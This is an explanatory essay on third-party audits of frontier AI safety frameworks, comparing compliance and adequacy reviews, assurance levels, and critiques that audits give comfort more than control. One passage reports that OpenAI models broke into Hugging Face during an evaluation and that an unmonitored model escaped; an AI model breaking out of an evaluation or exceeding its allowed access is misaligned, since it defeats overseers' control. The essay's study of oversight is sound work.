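# Do Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Work?

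## What a third-party audit of a safety framework is

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which severe risks they test their models for, the thresholds at which they act, and what they do then. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025). In a third-party audit, an outside body checks a developer's safety claims or practices against stated criteria, using evidence that the public cannot see.

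People want such audits because they lack information about whether a company kept to its policy. The staff who run the tests and switch on the safeguards know, but customers, governments and rival developers mostly do not. Homewood and colleagues add that senior managers, board members and employees in other teams may not know either.

### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework consists of the risk domains it covers, a threshold in each domain, the safeguards for each threshold, a rule for deciding whether to proceed, and someone who decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three "Tracked Categories" of capability, including cybersecurity and a combined category for biology and chemistry.

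A threshold describes the capabilities at which a model's existing precautions are no longer enough. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company wrote that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework therefore required stronger safeguards.

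One threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July 2026, for example, concerns chemical and biological weapons of kinds that already exist. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophe. For models past this threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a set of protections it calls ASL-3, which include automated filters on dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users exempt from the filters, paid searches for ways around the safeguards, and security controls. The policy also recommends that all developers in the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by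 using or stealing their models. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

A risk report is Anthropic's own written assessment of the dangers its models pose and how well its safeguards work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each report and make the final decision on any deployment that follows. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, hear about the decision afterwards. Both bodies need to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers already create.

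An auditor would need a lot of judgment to apply that clause, with its terms "significantly", "basic" and "strong argument". The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was closer to a checklist. Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the model had passed a threshold and the company had put the required safeguards in place and done a follow-up assessment. In the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends to all developers, arguing that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections might set the pace. A company cannot breach a recommendation in the way it can breach a commitment.

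The auditor also has to determine which text applies. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit laws in California and the European Union, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between late February and early July 2026.

### One release, four different checks

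Suppose a developer whose framework contains the weapons clause above is about to release a model. Several insiders and outsiders could examine the release, and they would look for different things.

An evaluator tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, the evaluator might have biologists ask the questions that a would-be weapon maker would need answered, then judge whether the model's answers would help. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, outside evaluators can rerun the developer's own tests, which is most useful when a result falls just short of a threshold. They can also check whether a test measures the right thing, since a quiz on pathogens may show that a model knows microbiology but reveal little about whether it could help build a weapon. They can attack the safeguards with their own methods, or lend expertise that the developer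 lacks. The Forum distinguishes this work from auditing and from checks on regulatory compliance. It also concedes that few organisations can do it and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare.

In a compliance review, the auditor checks whether the developer did what its framework says. For the imagined release, the auditor would check whether staff ran the tests on time and on the right version of the model, whether the filters were running, and whether the two named officials signed. The auditor may barely need to examine the model itself. Anthropic's review of its own first year shows the kinds of lapses such a review can find. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing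 out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step, so the scores may have understated what the model could do. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the late evaluations partly by extending the interval to six months, and the same delay would not have breached that longer deadline.

In an adequacy review, the reviewer judges whether the framework would control the risk even if the developer followed it exactly. The reviewer of the imagined release might accept that every filter was running but still conclude that a patient amateur could get around them, or that the threshold is too high. Anthropic has made different promises about the two kinds of review. Roughly once a year, it will commission a third-party review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments, focused on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It will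 "work toward" outside review of the reasoning in its risk reports. That review becomes compulsory if the Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows why compliance and adequacy are separate questions. OpenAI's models broke into the platform during an evaluation in the summer of 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI later admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped. A compliance reviewer would check whether the framework then in force required monitoring of that run. If it did not, OpenAI would pass, but an adequacy reviewer would ask why the framework had no such rule. OpenAI has since made a new form of monitoring mandatory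 for its most capable training runs, a requirement that adds about 20% to the computation those runs use.

Internal auditors could do much of this work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe internal audit as a function that reports directly to the board and is designed to have unrestricted access to the company's information. A developer may hire an outside firm to do it, so whether an audit is internal depends more on whom the auditor reports to than on who employs them. For the imagined release, an internal auditor might test whether a manager could override the release decision, or whether the logs would show an employee copying the model. The auditor would take the results to the board, and the public might never hear of them. An external auditor usually sees less, but can report to people who have no reason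 to take the company's word.

### Who relies on an audit, and how far

An audit involves three parties: the organisation under audit, the auditor, and the people who rely on the auditor's conclusion. Without people relying on that conclusion, the auditor is a consultant giving private advice. In frontier AI, those people have varied interests. A hospital that builds on a model wants to know that the safeguards work as described. A government may want early warning. Other developers also have a stake because, as Homewood and colleagues point out, some define acceptable risk by comparison with what competitors have already released.

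How far these people can rely on a conclusion depends on the work behind it. Assurance is the degree of confidence that an auditor means a conclusion to give its readers, and accountants distinguish two levels. For reasonable assurance the auditor gathers enough evidence to say something positive, such as "in our opinion the company complied in all material respects". This is a high level of confidence, though not certainty; a well-hidden breach can survive competent work. For limited assurance the auditor does less, mostly asking questions and looking for things that do not add up, and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest a failure. A hurried reader may take both for a clean bill of health. (Proposals made specifically for AI include a separate scale of AI Assurance Levels.)

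For the imagined release, an auditor giving limited assurance might read the sign-off papers and interview the safety team. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably also examine the logs, rerun a sample of the tests and confirm that the filters in the released product match the ones staff tested. Homewood and colleagues describe a similar range for compliance reviews. In their minimal version, an accounting firm reads published policies and organisation charts, and the developer tells the public only that a review took place and does not delay any release for the result. In their fullest version, subject experts join the accountants, and the team examines internal reports, interviews, monitoring systems and code. The developer publishes a summary and holds back certain actions until it complies in key areas. A developer could truthfully announce either version as a third-party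 compliance review.

The same paper reserves "audit" for more formal work, which typically checks compliance with legal duties, and uses "review" for checks against a company's own policy. The two also usually differ in how much assurance they provide. Both are third-party audits in the broader sense of the term.

### How an audit could make conduct safer

An audit report alone doesn't make anyone safer. Suppose the developer in the imagined release skipped the weapons knowledge test on the final version of the model and relied on results from an earlier one. For an audit to correct that, four things have to happen in order.

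First, the auditor must be able to see the breach. Test records with version numbers will reveal it, and a worried employee might, but published policies will not. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management, but warn that staff may censor themselves when a reviewer is present.

Next, the auditor must be able to recognise a breach from the records. If the framework only commits the company to testing its models "as appropriate", two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same gap is a breach. An auditor without the technical background might miss the gap, because the two versions can look like the same product.

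The auditor must then report the finding, plainly enough to matter, to someone outside the team responsible. A confidentiality agreement can prevent this, and so can the auditor's hope of being hired again next year.

Finally, someone with power over the release must act on the report. That may be the chief executive, the board, a regulator or a large customer. So far it has mostly been the developer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned run on hold in August 2026, and OpenAI made that decision itself.

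Suppose, for illustration, that the auditor has an 80% chance of getting past each of the four steps, given success at the one before. The chance that the breach ends in a correction is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Whatever the real numbers are, if the chance of getting past any one step is close to zero, so is the chance of a correction. For example, full access to a company's systems achieves little if nobody has to read the findings.

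Most disputes over AI audits concern particular links. Arguments about access and trade secrets concern the first link, and arguments about vague frameworks concern the second. The question of who chooses and pays the auditor mainly affects the third, though a dependent auditor may also be slow to recognise a breach. The legal force of a finding concerns the fourth. Evidence of success at one link, such as a reviewer gaining unusual access, therefore does not answer an objection about another.

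An audit may also change behaviour before it begins, because a developer that foresees all four steps may run the missing test before any auditor arrives. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. This support is modest because it concerns staff, while the most expensive decisions under a safety framework fall to executives, who may be weighing a delay against a rival's launch. The effect also presumably depends on the developer believing that the four steps would happen, since it has little to fear from an auditor who cannot see the records or cannot publish.

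### How outside checking began

Outside checks on frontier developers started informally. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The team also worked with Anthropic on its model Claude, and later became an independent organisation called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Some observers took METR for an auditor of these companies, but METR publicly said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations.

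METR's reasons closely match the links of the chain. The team lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks), and it never had the final version, which OpenAI acknowledged was more capable in some relevant respects. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its findings would affect the decision to release.

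In October 2025 METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts for the review. Outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks lagged behind this kind of review of risk arguments, and in December 2025 Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence of such checks. In September 2026 METR published a summary of what it called an independent evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before release. Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its systems, documents and staff.

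## The case that audits make developers' safety claims trustworthy

Most of these early checks took place under private contracts, and the developers had a large say in the terms. The most detailed proposal for better checks is *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who call for third-party audits with much deeper access than most outside evaluators had at the time. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, has founded a non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), to push for such audits. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch, some of it from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

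Five of the paper's 48 authors also worked on the compliance review paper by Homewood and colleagues, and others belong to organisations that could win auditing work, such as METR and Apollo Research. The advocates' agreement with one another is therefore not much evidence that they are right.

### Why a developer's own word is not enough

At present, a developer mostly judges its own safety, using evidence that outsiders cannot inspect. Brundage and colleagues see two problems with this. First, the staff may not understand the risks of what they have built, especially if a close-knit team has dismissed its own doubts. Second, the company has an incentive to conclude that its model is safe, because it wants to release it before its rivals release theirs. A safety team facing a launch date may feel pressure to test less or approve the release early. An auditor brings different expertise and,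 ideally, has nothing to gain from the launch.

Publishing more would only partly help. A full description of the safeguards would help people trying to get around them, and few readers could interpret the technical records. In finance, independent auditors read confidential material and publish a conclusion that outsiders can use, and the authors want the same for AI. They add that an auditor who audits several developers can compare them and spread good practices.

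Some evidence supports the claim that outsiders notice what insiders miss. Government institutes in the UK and the US tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. But finding problems in models doesn't show that an auditor can judge a company's decisions. The authors rely on examples from other industries to show the dangers of self-assessment. In their view, commercial pressure overrode safety concerns about Boeing's 737 MAX under a system that let the company certify too much of its own work.

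### Why audit the company as well as the model

An auditor can correctly assess the version of a model they test and still misjudge the danger the model poses. Suppose that in the imagined release an auditor attacks the public product for three weeks and finds that the filters on weapons questions hold. The company might also run an internal version without those filters, or a custom version for one large customer. Staff might loosen a filter the following week. The model might refuse a dangerous request in a chat window but help with it inside a program that chains many requests together. Or a thief might copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it without filters.

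Brundage and colleagues call these abstraction errors, mistakes that come from treating one part of a company as representative of the whole. To avoid them, an auditor would examine the company's models and the systems around them, its computing hardware, and its governance. Hardware matters because someone may have used chips the company can't account for to train a model that nobody mentioned to the auditor. Governance covers who makes safety decisions and whether the culture tolerates cutting corners. Examining it also helps an auditor decide how far to trust the company's documents, since a safety report is less reliable if its writer had reasons to please the people planning the launch.

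The argument for this part of the case is good, because each of the errors could plainly happen. But the authors have no results showing that a company-wide audit catches more of these errors than model testing does, and they acknowledge that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist when they wrote.

### Four levels of assurance

Company-wide audits can vary in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions.

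| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a small set of internal documents; interviews with key staff | No glaring problems in the one system under audit. The auditor takes most company statements at face value. |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; interviews across teams | Would catch sloppiness, cherry-picked test results and gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled. Assumes the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. |
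| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Would catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. Could miss extremely sophisticated deception. |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Holds even if a company with large resources tries hard to cheat. Strong enough to support an international treaty. |

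The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, but concede that work at this level would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. With "very high uncertainty", they estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

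The argument for audits starts from the premise that companies have a motive to mislead, yet the two audit levels within reach both assume that the company isn't deliberately deceiving the auditor. An AAL-2 audit would still be useful because the auditor would rerun some of the company's tests, which could reveal failures caused by carelessness or wishful thinking. But an audit below AAL-3 would not reassure someone who suspects a hidden training run.

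### Starting smaller, with compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues defend the narrower idea of a compliance review. They hope such reviews will improve compliance and reassure people both outside and inside the company. If developers could see that a competitor was keeping to its safety measures, they might feel less pressure to rush out untested models. Boards, and bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, would get a detailed account of any shortfalls.

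The paper acknowledges several drawbacks of these reviews. Reviewers need sensitive information and could leak it. The paper cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, but that count isn't specific to auditors, so it is weak evidence of how often auditors cause leaks. Reviews also require fees and the time of managers and lawyers, which may make them too expensive for small developers. A reviewer might pass a company that should have failed in order to keep a large client, or mistakenly fail a company that had done nothing wrong and so harm it. Employees also have a legal reason to withhold information, since a review showing that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could help to prove negligence in court.

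Homewood and colleagues think developers can manage these problems with ordinary audit practices, such as logging which files a reviewer opens or choosing a reviewer who sells them no other services. They infer this from other industries and cite no completed review of a frontier safety framework.

Choosing a reviewer is hard because no type of firm has all the skills needed. The authors rate the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) high on risk management, compliance work, reputation and handling secrets, but low on AI expertise. Evaluation firms such as METR know frontier AI well but had no experience of compliance reviews. Consultancies, AI audit firms, security auditors and law firms each have their own gaps, so the more demanding reviews the authors describe add other experts to the accounting firm. The ratings are the authors' judgement and are not based on a comparison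 of finished reviews.

Organisation charts and board minutes show a reviewer only how a company intends to govern itself, and process documents show that procedures exist. Interviews and observation can reveal whether staff follow those procedures, and logs and code can reveal whether the safeguards run. Each successive type of source gives the reviewer more confidence but could also do more damage if leaked.

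The reviewer then has to rate compliance. Grading each commitment as written is cheap but leaves a lot to interpretation. The company can instead first turn its commitments into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can test. In the authors' invented example, the aim is to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) accurate after release. The controls include naming two staff members to monitor it and reviewing the threats every quarter. The reviewer tests a random sample of controls and notes any that are missing. The authors also describe scoring each process on a five-step maturity scale, but think this probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

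Developers can disclose anything from nothing about an audit to a detailed report with planned fixes. In the authors' middle option, the developer publishes the overall result and sends a summary to business customers, industry bodies and relevant government bodies. The authors acknowledge that a bare announcement gives the public very little assurance.

### A market of licensed verifiers

Both proposals leave open who decides what counts as safe enough. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a market-based answer, as has the non-profit Fathom. The government would set outcomes and license private verifiers to check that developers achieve them. For instance, it might set a maximum level of risk for developers in some domain and leave the methods to the private sector. In principle, the government could then avoid writing technical rules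 that soon go out of date, and it could control the verifiers by threatening to withdraw their licences.

Outcomes are hard to observe for the risks that safety frameworks cover. A regulator can count plane crashes to see whether an airline inspector has been too lenient. But if no AI catastrophe has happened, the regulator can't easily tell whether a verifier kept the risk low or was lucky.

Brundage and colleagues mention government risk targets without endorsing them. They want private firms to do most of the auditing under public supervision, arguing that governments struggle to hire enough experts and to keep up with the technology. They also worry about giving any one institution too much power over AI.

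Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, give government a larger role in auditing. They compared nine cases from high-risk industries, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe and uncertain, claims were costly to verify and information was sensitive. They therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms could handle governance and security audits, as well as tests that use only a model's ordinary inputs and outputs. Under that division, a private firm would probably review whether a developer complies with its safety framework.

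Even so, the public bodies might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union. The study describes how industries divide the work but does not measure whether those arrangements make anyone safer. It assumes that auditing works better when the type of auditor suits the industry.

### Where the demand would come from

Advocates want audits to begin before the law requires them. Brundage and colleagues argue that buyers currently can't tell a careful developer from a careless one because both can make the same claims, so the careful developer pays for precautions that earn it little. A credible audit would let buyers tell the two apart. A hospital or government agency could then rely on one shared assessment instead of examining the model itself, and developers would seek audits to win those customers. Investors could also use the results to judge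 which companies carry hidden risks.

Insurers could give developers a financial reason to agree to audits. Some have begun to exclude AI harms from their policies because they have too little information to price them. An audit could supply that information. An insurer might then offer better terms to a business that builds on an audited model, and the business would prefer that model. Brundage expects this to happen quickly. "Insurance moves fast," he said, according to The Decoder. He also thinks insurers could demand audits from the developers themselves.

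So far this is mostly prediction, with some support from history. Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, built a business on certification, which companies paid for because customers avoided products without it. The nearest example in AI is an underwriting standard proposed by the AI Underwriting Company, under which insurers could distinguish audited models from unaudited ones. Two of the company's staff co-wrote the paper that cites the standard, and the company also funds AVERI.

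Brundage and colleagues doubt that markets will be enough. Some frontier developers barely sell to businesses, and others may gain in the short term by cutting corners. They also think insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI systems than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models, which are what safety frameworks mostly concern. An insurer might insist on checking whether an AI agent deletes a customer's files, yet take little interest in whether the threshold for weapons capabilities is too high. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to require audits when buying AI for uses such as health and defence, but leave open whether a broader legal mandate should follow.

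### The conditions that advocates attach

Most advocates claim only that well-designed audits work. Brundage and colleagues say this requires meaningful standards and strong incentives to meet them, and they find few substantive standards in existing law. They argue that lead auditors should hold no shares in the company and that their pay should not depend on the result. Since an auditor may still hope for repeat business, Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 towards payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want a supervisory body that can inspect auditors' work and revoke their accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

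Other conditions concern the audit itself. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company. A favourable conclusion should lapse when the model or its safeguards change significantly. Participation also has to be wide. If only careful developers pay for audits, they are at a competitive disadvantage, and the public stays exposed to the least careful developers.

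The case depends on so many conditions that it is hard to test. When an audit fails, an advocate can usually find a condition that was missing. For instance, Brundage and colleagues attribute the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard to the auditors' dependence on a few large clients. They may well be right, but under this explanation two of the worst counterexamples no longer count against the general claim.

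Homewood and colleagues propose a less demanding first attempt, a minimalist review that they think the leading developers could manage now. But they warn that checking vague commitments can turn into box-ticking, and the minimalist reviewer grades the commitments as written, using only high-level documents. A developer could commission this review and still meet very few of the conditions that the larger case for audits depends on.

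## The case that audits produce comfort more than control

Sceptics expect most audits of safety frameworks to resemble that minimalist review, even when the auditors are honest and the developers willing. They argue that audits mostly reassure people that someone has a danger under control, and that this reassurance can grow even if the control remains weak. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, made the best-known version of this argument in a pamphlet, *The Audit Explosion* (1994), and a book, *The Audit Society* (1997). He was writing when British governments were extending audit from company accounts to public services such as universities.

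### Checking the controls instead of the work

An auditor can't watch a large organisation do all its work. Power argued that auditors therefore examine the systems an organisation uses to check itself, a practice he called "the control of control".

Suppose the framework behind the imagined release requires staff to review every conversation flagged by the weapons filter within 24 hours, so that they notice anyone working towards a weapon. The auditor can't read millions of conversations, but can count how many were flagged and how many staff reviewed on time, and can check whether a manager signed the monthly summary. If staff reviewed 98% on time, the auditor will probably report that the developer complied. The auditor still doesn't know whether the staff would recognise someone building a weapon, or how many worrying conversations the filter missed.

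This indirect checking makes sense when a control reliably produces the result people want. Accountants can test that link, for example by comparing a sample of recorded payments with the bank's own statements. Testing whether closing flagged conversations on time prevents attacks is much harder. Even so, Anthropic has limited its promised yearly review to procedures.

Power also argued that organisations remake themselves to be auditable. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) traces the growth of auditing to this habit of building control systems and reporting structures for inspection. In the example, the most valuable safety work might come from an experienced analyst who spends two days on one odd conversation, but the records show that work as a single case closed late. Managers who expect an audit have a reason to prefer ten people who close cases quickly.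 They also have a reason to rewrite the framework, because an auditor can test "close flagged conversations within 24 hours" much more easily than "notice people who are building weapons".

Homewood and colleagues suggest turning commitments into testable controls. This carries the same danger, because staff may start to treat the control as the goal. According to Power, critics have documented this in many audited organisations, along with more bureaucracy and less trust in professional judgement.

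Finally, Power argues that when a company collapses after a clean report, people tend to conclude that the audit was too narrow or the auditor too close to the client, and they call for more auditing. For instance, after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and companies then kept far more detailed records of their internal controls than the law required. Brundage and colleagues follow the same pattern when they blame Enron on the auditor's dependence on large clients and propose a better kind of audit.

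This pattern doesn't show that auditing is useless. People also demand more inspections after a plane crash, and that may be the right response if inspections work imperfectly. Distinguishing useless audits from imperfect ones would require knowing how many failures audits prevent, and a prevented failure rarely leaves a record.

### When procedures and work come apart

Twenty years before *The Audit Society*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* why an organisation might keep procedures that do little for its work. They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects rational organisations to have them. Adopting these structures brings legitimacy and resources and makes an organisation more likely to survive, whether or not they help it do its work. When the structures conflict with the work, the organisation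 decouples them, keeping the formal procedures for outsiders to see while the work goes on unaffected. According to the paper, such organisations even reduce internal coordination and control to stay legitimate, since managers who looked closely might discover that the procedures and the work had separated.

A developer's compliance team might close every flagged conversation on time while the people who decide on releases never learn what the team found. A thorough compliance review could expose this if the framework requires the findings to inform release decisions. The auditor would interview the decision-makers and look for the findings in their documents.

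Power draws on Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell for another form of decoupling, which is harder to catch. In means-ends decoupling, staff do follow the procedure, but it contributes little to its purpose. Bromley and Powell see this most often where the purpose is vague and nobody is sure how to achieve it. Safety frameworks fit that description well, because developers have little experience of which precautions would stop a catastrophe and have not agreed on how much risk is acceptable.

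In the example, the staff might carefully read every flagged conversation, while the filter flags only crude questions and misses subtle ones. Only an adequacy review would find the problem, so a developer could pass an honest and competent compliance review every year and still have a faulty filter.

### How auditors become comfortable

No sample of records can prove that a company's accounts are correct, so auditors also have to decide when to stop while some doubt remains. In a field study of accounting firms' audit teams published in 1993, Brian Pentland found that auditors stopped when they felt comfortable. They relied partly on gut feeling, and their comfort passed up the team as senior auditors relied on junior colleagues' signatures and the partner in charge relied on the senior auditors'. Pentland compared the process to a ritual that turns untrustworthy numbers into numbers that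 the auditors and the public can accept.

A later field study, *Fear and risk in the audit process*, qualifies this account. Bertrand Malsch and two colleagues studied 44 professionals in the French branch of a large audit firm, according to Smith School of Business' *Fear and Auditing*. The auditors felt comfortable only at the end of an audit. Until then, they mostly feared getting something wrong, and their firm encouraged this fear to keep them alert. They sound more careful than Pentland's ritual might suggest. But they also worked to relieve their fear so they could deliver a conclusion, and their relief is weak evidence that the conclusion was right.

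Suppose a junior auditor at the imagined developer notices that staff closed some flagged conversations in under ten seconds. The team explains that these were obvious false alarms. This is plausible, so the auditor records it and moves on, and the partner later sees a complete file with no open questions. An experienced financial auditor might have learned from past frauds when to distrust such an explanation. Auditors of safety frameworks have had few chances to learn this, because few of these audits have taken place and the catastrophes they concern have not happened. They may take comfort from tidy records and friendly, open staff.

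### What readers take from a clean report

The public often thinks that an audit guarantees more than the auditor undertook to check. Accountants call this the expectation gap. In the example, the auditor concludes that staff reviewed flagged conversations on time in all material respects. A hospital that buys the model may take this to mean that independent experts found the model safe. METR faced a similar misunderstanding in 2023, when it had to explain that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude.

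Clearer reports would help if readers simply misunderstand what an audit is, but they would help less if the auditor did poor work or the standard required too little of the auditor. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose should make reports clearer, but they come with no estimate of the share of breaches that an audit at each level would catch.

The share of breaches an auditor catches greatly affects how reliable a clean report is. Suppose 30 of 100 developers have seriously breached their frameworks, and auditors never accuse a developer falsely. An auditor who catches 80% of breaches would find 24 and miss 6. Of the auditor's 76 clean reports, 6 would be wrong, so a developer with a clean report would still have about an 8% chance of being in breach. If the auditor caught only 20% of breaches, 24 of 94 clean reports would be wrong, and that chance would rise to about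 26%.

More generally, if the auditor catches a share *d* of breaches, the chance of a breach after a clean report is

0.3 × (1 − *d*) / [0.3 × (1 − *d*) + 0.7].

If *d* is zero, the chance stays at 30% and readers learn nothing from the report. With the weaker auditor it falls by only about four percentage points, yet readers see the same clean report the stronger auditor would have issued. If they wrongly assume the stronger auditor did the work, they will underestimate the risk by a factor of more than three. A reader who thinks the two auditors are equally likely should put the risk at about 18%.

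A weak audit can be worse than none if the comfort it gives leads people to drop other precautions. Suppose a large customer's own checks missed 15 of the 30 breaches. If the customer relies on the weaker auditor instead, it will miss 24. If it keeps its own checks and they work independently of the audit, it will miss only 12. The sceptics' case therefore depends heavily on whether people replace their own checks with an audit or use both. The answer probably differs between a government with its own testers and a small business with none.

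### Why competition could reward the weaker auditor

In this example, a developer that knows it is in breach has a 20% chance of a clean report from the stronger auditor and an 80% chance from the weaker one, which is probably also quicker and cheaper. Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst who wrote his doctorate on the economics of AI, argued in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (2026) that a market of competing verifiers would encourage developers to choose weaker auditors. He was responding to Fathom's plan for licensed verifiers. Participation in that plan is voluntary, and developers that take part gain partial protection from some kinds of legal liability.

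Verifiers earn their income from the developers they check. If a verifier demands more than the government's minimum, its clients must spend more time and money, and they can switch to a rival. Scholl therefore expects verifiers to enforce the minimum and compete on speed and cost. Scholl also argues that under Fathom's proposal, the only serious penalty a verifier can impose would cut off its own revenue. Hadfield and Clark's similar proposal would at least let a verifier impose meaningful penalties on a developer.

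In theory the government can discipline a lax verifier by withdrawing its licence, but the harm may appear only years later, as Scholl says it did with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. By then the verifier has collected its fees. The penalty may also be small. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of $745,000. Clients did abandon Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, but Scholl notes that governments have since chosen to keep large accounting firms in business because so few remain.

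Scholl also doubts that customers will insist on strict verifiers, as Brundage and colleagues hope some will. People who buy a building want a strict fire code because they don't want it to burn down. Some AI buyers might prefer a developer with a lenient verifier, because they expect such a developer to concentrate on features they can use. They might accept the risk partly because much of the harm from a serious failure would fall on other people. The government could assign verifiers at random so that developers couldn't choose a lenient one, but Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers better at measuring safety.

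Scholl's argument about incentives is persuasive, but he goes too far in concluding that such a market could never be sensible if safety is the main goal. If the minimum were demanding and the government could check that verifiers enforced it, competition to meet it cheaply would do little harm. That check would be difficult, though, while there are no AI catastrophes to count. Scholl's evidence also comes from finance, and he cites no case of an AI verifier losing work for being too strict. His criticism applies less to an audit system with close public supervision and payment arrangements that don't reward leniency.

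Some critics accuse companies of "audit washing", by analogy with "greenwashing", when they use a shallow or narrow audit to look safer than they are. This accusation implies a motive, whereas Power's argument holds even if everyone acts in good faith. The motive is hard to prove from outside, because a developer that wants an easy certificate might publish the same announcement as one sincerely trying a modest first review. The scope of the audit would be better evidence, especially if the developer had kept the auditor away from the areas where it had most to hide.

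### What Power has conceded

In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) acknowledges weaknesses in the original argument and discusses criticisms that the 1997 book concentrated on the United Kingdom, tended to "sample on the dependent variable", and didn't explain how the effects of auditing persist and change. Researchers sample on the dependent variable when they choose cases because the outcome they want to explain has already occurred. Someone who studies only organisations that audits have distorted can describe the distortion well, but can't say how often it happens or whether audits caused it. This is a serious problem for anyone using the book to predict how audits will affect AI developers.

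Technology may also weaken the point about the control of control. In the self-critical essay *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, Power (2022) writes that the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance are blurring, and asks how the thesis should change as a result. AI developers already have digital records of much of the activity an auditor cares about. An auditor with enough access might test the filter itself by searching the conversations it did not flag.

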